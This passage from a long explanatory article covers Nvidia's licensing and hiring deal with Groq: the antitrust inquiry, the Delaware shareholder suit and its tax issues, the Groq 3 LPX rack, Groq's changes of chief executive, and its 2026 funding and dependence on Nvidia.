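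The maximum fine for failing to notify is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million a year, which would hardly hurt Nvidia. The department could also challenge the deal as harmful to competition, whether or not Nvidia had to notify, but it might struggle to undo the deal because a court can cancel a licence but cannot make engineers go back to Groq. Kazimirov argues in *Nvidia’s Quasi-Merger With Groq Raises Unique Remedy Concerns* that a remedy he had proposed for similar deals between language-model companies would not work for chipmakers.

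### The Delaware suit

The Delaware suit is about whether Groq's shareholders got a fair deal, while the antitrust dispute is about Nvidia's competitors and customers. Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, engineers who had left Groq before the agreement, filed the suit in the Court of Chancery on 2 October 2026. The South Korean article names Nvidia as a defendant, but this is probably wrong, since Law360 lists only Groq's directors and a former officer, and Downing also describes a suit against the board.

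Sources also disagree on whether the two men still own shares. Law360 calls them former stockholders, while 金融界 reports that they kept their shares. This could affect which claims they can bring, because in Delaware former stockholders can usually sue over their own losses but not on the company's behalf.

Rubin and Serebrin say the deal was in effect a sale of the company and Groq's board should have let shareholders vote on it. Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law requires holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve before a company can "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of its assets. In *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), the Court of Chancery asked whether the assets were quantitatively vital to the company, and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the company's existence and purpose.

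The plaintiffs say the deal left shareholders with little more than a shell, and the facts support them on both the company's value and its staff. Investors valued the rest of Groq at $3.5 billion in August 2026, and the licence fee was nearly five times that. Groq also lost most of its engineers, which forces a chip designer to become a different kind of company.

It is harder to say whether Groq sold anything. It still owns its technology and can use it or license it again. An exclusive licence that lasted as long as the patents would look much more like a sale, because the owner would have little left. Groq could not sell its engineers, though it could help Nvidia hire them all at once.

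Delaware courts also tend to respect a company's chosen legal form. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), the state's Supreme Court upheld a sale of assets that had the same effect as a merger but gave shareholders fewer rights. Under the antitrust regulation, by contrast, officials must look past the form, so the Justice Department could conclude that the deal was an acquisition and a Delaware judge could still find that it needed no shareholder vote. But *Hariton* involved a transaction that the law expressly covered. There does not seem to be a Delaware ruling on whether a non-exclusive licence combined with mass hiring amounts to a sale of substantially all assets, and a judge might be reluctant to let boards avoid a vote so easily.

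A vote might well have passed, since the payout valued Groq at nearly three times its September price. The plaintiffs' complaint about the price may therefore matter more. They say the board ran no process to get the best price, and that the payout did not reflect the future growth of Groq's technology or its extra value to Nvidia. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors who sell control of a company must try to get the best price reasonably available, which often means approaching other bidders. But nobody bought control of Groq. Its shareholders still owned the company after the deal and could sell it later. The plaintiffs therefore need to persuade the court that the licence was their only real chance to be paid for the business Groq had built.

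If *Revlon* does not apply, the court would normally defer to the directors' judgement. But if the plaintiffs show that most of the board had a conflict of interest, the directors would usually have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Ross had the clearest conflict, since he negotiated as Groq's chief executive and went to work for the buyer. The plaintiffs say that managers profited heavily while ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars. But several directors represented investment funds, which mostly made money as other shareholders did, through the payout on their shares. They had good reason to want a high price, unless they received something extra or preferred fast cash to a larger sum later.

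The plaintiffs also object to the tax on the deal. When a buyer pays shareholders directly for their shares, the shareholders owe tax on their gains, but the company owes nothing. Groq received the $17 billion as income, so it owed corporate tax, and its shareholders then owed tax of their own. At 21%, the corporate tax comes to $3.57 billion. Groq's past losses could have reduced this by not much more than a fifth. Axios put Groq's total venture funding at around $3.3 billion, nearly twice the sum of its known share sales, and losing all of that would have reduced the tax by about $690 million.

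The shareholders' real loss from the structure was probably smaller than the tax bill. Nvidia can deduct the goodwill from its taxable income, normally over 15 years, which would save it about $3 billion at the same rate. A company that buys shares does not usually get this deduction, so Nvidia might have offered less for the shares than it did for the licence. The tax is also relevant to the antitrust inquiry because Groq's directors accepted a large, immediate cost, and one obvious thing they could have received in return was a quick deal without a merger review.

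Groq says the suit has no merit and that it will defend itself vigorously. It also says the agreement brought substantial value to the company, its investors and its employees. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling or of any result from the Justice Department's inquiry.

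## Where Ross went and who has run Groq since

Ross and Madra went to Nvidia to work on the licensed technology, but their titles and duties there are unclear. The product that came out of the deal is much better documented.

### The Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU, a new generation of Groq's chip, at its GTC conference in March 2026, less than three months after the agreement. It ships the chips in a 256-chip rack called the Groq 3 LPX (Deutscher, 2026, *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*). CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) put the release in the second half of the year, and Nvidia (2026) announced on 24 August that the rack was in full production.

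Three months is far too short to design a chip. *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, by morethanmoore, reports that before the deal Groq was already taping out its next chip (sending the finished design to the manufacturer) and had missed deadlines that Ross had set. Much of the Groq 3 design therefore probably dates from Ross's time at Groq.

The rack works beside the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, and the two divide the work much as Ross's engineers did in their 2025 experiments. Most of a language model's many layers have two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention needs a stored record of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. The feed-forward network's weights, which hold much of what the model learned in training, stay the same size. The GPUs hold the record in their large memories, while the LPUs keep the feed-forward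 weights in their small, fast on-chip memory. To produce each token, the GPUs compute attention for a layer and pass the result to the LPUs, which apply the feed-forward network and pass their result back for the next layer.

Nvidia describes two other ways to pair the racks. One set of chips can process the user's prompt while another generates the answer. Alternatively, a small, fast model can predict several tokens ahead, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. A program called Dynamo assigns work to the chips.

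Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, measured a median speed of 3,431 tokens a second on the LPX running Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, with 100,000 tokens of context. That is more than eleven times the speed of Groq's first chips on Llama. Gemma is less than half the size of that Llama model, so the comparison overstates the improvement, which is still clearly large.

Nebius, one of Groq's competitors, was the first cloud company to adopt the LPX. Nvidia said Groq itself planned to be "among the platform's earliest adopters".

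### Edwards, Winter and Gupta

Groq has had three chief executives since Ross.

| Chief executive | Took over | Previous job |
|---|---|---|
| Simon Edwards | 24 December 2025 | Groq's chief financial officer |
| Adam Winter | Late May 2026 | An executive in Groq's international business |
| Sachin Gupta | About 2 December 2026 | Head of infrastructure and solutions at Google Cloud |

Edwards took over because Ross was leaving, and he ran Groq while the Nvidia deal closed and the first payments came in. By the end of May Winter was replacing him, according to Aesop Academy (2026), which summarised reports by Axios and TechCrunch. Groq confirmed Winter's position on 22 June, but did not mention Edwards or explain the change. It said that the board and the two lead investors, Disruptive and Infinitum, had worked with management since the deal to focus the company on cloud inference. This is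 a guess from the timing, but a finance chief was a natural choice to see through a complicated transaction, and the investors may then have wanted someone with more experience building a business.

Winter had spent more than a decade at Cisco and then worked in cloud computing, cybersecurity and AI. According to Groq's leadership page, he joined in 2024 to lead the company's international business, though Moazami had the title of president there in 2025. Winter was chief executive throughout the summer of 2026, although *Groq CEO sees GPU and LPU as complementary* (Liang, 2026) gave the title to Ross, and *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026) gave it to Wightman.

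Gupta replaced Winter immediately, as the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Groq призначила колишнього топменеджера Google Cloud Сачіна Гупту на пост СЕО* (2026). He had worked at Cisco for nearly 23 years, eventually running enterprise networking, before he joined Google Cloud. There he led global expansion and the engineers working on networking, storage and reliability. In an open letter, he wrote that Google Cloud added more than 20 regions while he was there. He also built Google Distributed Cloud, which lets customers run Google's services in their own data centres, into a business worth billions of dollars.

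This experience is very relevant to a company that wants to open data centres quickly. It is less clear why Groq replaced Winter after six months. According to ITBear's *Groq任命前谷歌云高管古普塔为CEO，推进AI推理云扩张* (2026), Forbes wrote that Gupta's arrival ended Groq's search for a new chief executive. The board may therefore have seen Winter as a temporary choice. It is also unclear whether Winter has stayed at Groq in another role.

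Alex Davis of Disruptive was probably the most powerful person at Groq in 2026, whoever was chief executive. He was chairman by June and executive chairman by August, a title that usually means helping run the company as well as leading the board. His firm led both of the year's funding rounds, and in November he was discussing the next one with investors himself.

### The rest of the 2026 team

None of the executives Groq listed in 2025 appears on the leadership page it published under Winter, but some of the new team had worked at Groq before the Nvidia deal. Matt Eng, the chief financial officer, was a long-standing Groq manager who had earlier worked at the software companies VMware and Pivotal. Scott Albin, the head of commercial and customer business, had run GroqCloud and, either before or at the same time, Groq's Asia-Pacific business.

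The other top executives came from outside Groq. Alan Rice, the chief operating officer, had worked on data centres at Meta and at Elon Musk's xAI, after a career in nuclear submarine operations in the US Navy. Sinclair Schuller, the chief technology officer, and Rakesh Malhotra, the chief product officer, started in July. They had worked together at Apprenda, a cloud software company that Schuller founded, and then co-founded the consulting firm Nuvalence, which EY bought in 2024. Kelly Kozich, formerly a lawyer at Intel, was head of legal, and Jacquie Hettinger was head of people.

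Their backgrounds are in data centres, business software, sales and finance. Schuller is responsible for hardware as well as software, but Groq's biographies of the eight do not mention any chip design experience. The team is sensible for a cloud operator but would be strange for a company planning to develop its own next processor.

### From chipmaker to neocloud

Groq now calls itself a neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI computing. Some customers rent whole machines to run their own software, and others pay by the token to use models that Groq runs. Gupta told Forbes that Groq used to be essentially a chip company and would now concentrate on the cloud.

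In August 2026 Groq had 13 data centres across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, with a total capacity of 54 megawatts (Groq, 2026). Deutscher gives 57, but Groq's own figure was still about 54 in December. Cloud companies measure their size in megawatts because electricity supply limits how many chips they can run. Groq's sites average about four megawatts each, and together they have less than 2% of the three gigawatts of inference capacity that OpenAI agreed to take from Nvidia.

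Groq plans to grow to more than 200 megawatts in 2027, using Nvidia's LPX and Vera Rubin systems. GroqCloud was apparently not yet running on LPX racks in August, although Deutscher reported that it was. A week after that report, Groq still described bringing the racks online, with Dell's help, as a future step. In December Gupta also placed the expansion in 2027. Until then, GroqCloud depends mainly on the older LPUs.

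The new hardware has also changed what Groq sells. In June it argued that most AI clouds were built for training, and that inference would eventually need 15 to 20 times as much computing. By August it was offering clusters of Nvidia hardware for both training and inference. LPUs cannot train models, so Groq will presumably use the Rubin GPUs for training.

### The money raised in 2026

Groq raised $650 million in June from existing investors. Disruptive and Infinitum led the round and agreed to buy whatever the other shareholders turned down. Groq did not disclose a valuation. In August it announced another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, in a round again led by Disruptive, with "planned participation" from Nvidia.

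Dina pointed out that the $3.5 billion valuation was roughly half the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq in September 2025. In the meantime, Groq had received $17 billion for the licence and paid much of it out to shareholders, so the drop was not simply a loss to them. The $3.5 billion was the price of what remained, including the new cash. It is weaker evidence of Groq's value than a price set by an outsider, because the lead investor was the chairman's own firm.

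Forbes put Groq's annual revenue at about $100 million at the time of the Nvidia deal, according to ITBear. That is about a fifth of the reduced forecast for 2025. It also means the August investors valued the company at about 35 times its revenue. Groq has not disclosed its revenue since, but says it has no debt.

The $1 billion probably won't cover the planned expansion. Groq wants to add 146 megawatts, which would cost about $2.9 billion at the rate of HUMAIN's project with AMD, about $20 million a megawatt, though the two projects may not include the same things. This helps explain why Davis soon sought more. In November he discussed a further round at a valuation of $8 billion before the new money, according to EconoTimes' *Groq Executive Chairman Pitches $8 Billion Pre-Money Series B Valuation* (2026). The equivalent valuation in August was $3.15 billion. Groq would be asking investors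 to pay about two and a half times as much for a company that had gained a new chief executive and early access to Nvidia's racks but had not yet built the extra capacity. The talks were continuing when Gupta started.

### The new legal name and the "Series A"

Groq issued its June announcement as "Groq, Inc." and its August one as "Groq LLC", so the business either changed from a corporation to a limited liability company that summer or moved into a different entity.

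Under Delaware law, a corporation can convert into a limited liability company and remain the same legal entity, with the same property and debts. The law firm Paul Hastings (2026) lists the Nvidia licence and both funding rounds as work for a single client, Groq, which fits a simple conversion. But a week after the August round, Nvidia still stated that it used the names "Groq" and "LPU" under licence from "Groq, Inc." Nvidia may not have updated the wording, or the original corporation may still exist and own the trademarks, with the cloud business in a separate company. The business is certainly the same, with the same service and many of the same owners, but it is unclear whether the legal entity is.

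The reorganisation probably also explains why Groq called the August round a Series A. Companies normally use that name for their first large round from venture investors, but Groq had been selling shares to such investors since 2016. Groq did not explain its choice, but if it issued a new set of shares after the payout, it could reasonably have restarted the lettering. The name also helped Groq present itself as a new company.

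### How independent Groq is

In June Groq described itself as "an independent, U.S.-based company". That claim is good if it means that Nvidia does not own or control Groq, but weak if it means that Groq can develop its own technology. Groq also relies heavily on Nvidia to obtain hardware.

Nvidia bought no shares in the December 2025 deal. The August investors together bought 10% of Groq in a round led by Disruptive, so any stake Nvidia bought in that round must be smaller than 10%. Groq later referred to Nvidia's "participation" as though it were settled, but neither company has disclosed the amount. Disruptive and Infinitum are both represented on Groq's board, but there are no reports of Nvidia having a seat. A small shareholding would not give Nvidia control, though if it did invest, some of the money would probably return to it as payment for racks.

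Groq still owns its designs, and says it has the only engineers in the world with experience running LPUs at scale. That is an advantage for a cloud company, but running chips is different from designing them, and Nebius and other LPX customers will soon gain the same experience. Downing reported that the former engineers suing Groq's directors say the deal handed Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it. In practice, Groq's plans support them, because it intends to buy Nvidia's version of its own chip and has not announced a successor of its own. It is also unclear whether Groq has any rights to the improvements Nvidia makes.

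Groq depends on Nvidia most for supply. If Groq keeps its present LPUs running and reaches 200 megawatts with Nvidia systems, the Nvidia systems will account for nearly three-quarters of its capacity. Nvidia will then determine what Groq pays for most of its equipment and when it arrives, while selling the same racks to Groq's competitors. In August Groq joined Nvidia's programme for approved cloud companies, which certifies that it can build and run systems to Nvidia's designs and standards. Groq called this "independent confirmation" of its quality, but Nvidia is its supplier, its licensee and a prospective shareholder.

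Groq argues that the partnership gives it early access to very fast hardware that its staff already understand, without the cost of developing a chip. Many of its rivals depend on Nvidia too, and Dina observed that would-be challengers increasingly find it easier to work with Nvidia than to fight it. These are good commercial reasons for the arrangement, but they leave Groq dependent on Nvidia for its supply of chips. Groq could reduce that dependence by buying from AMD or by commissioning a new chip based on its own designs, but it does not seem to have announced plans for either.
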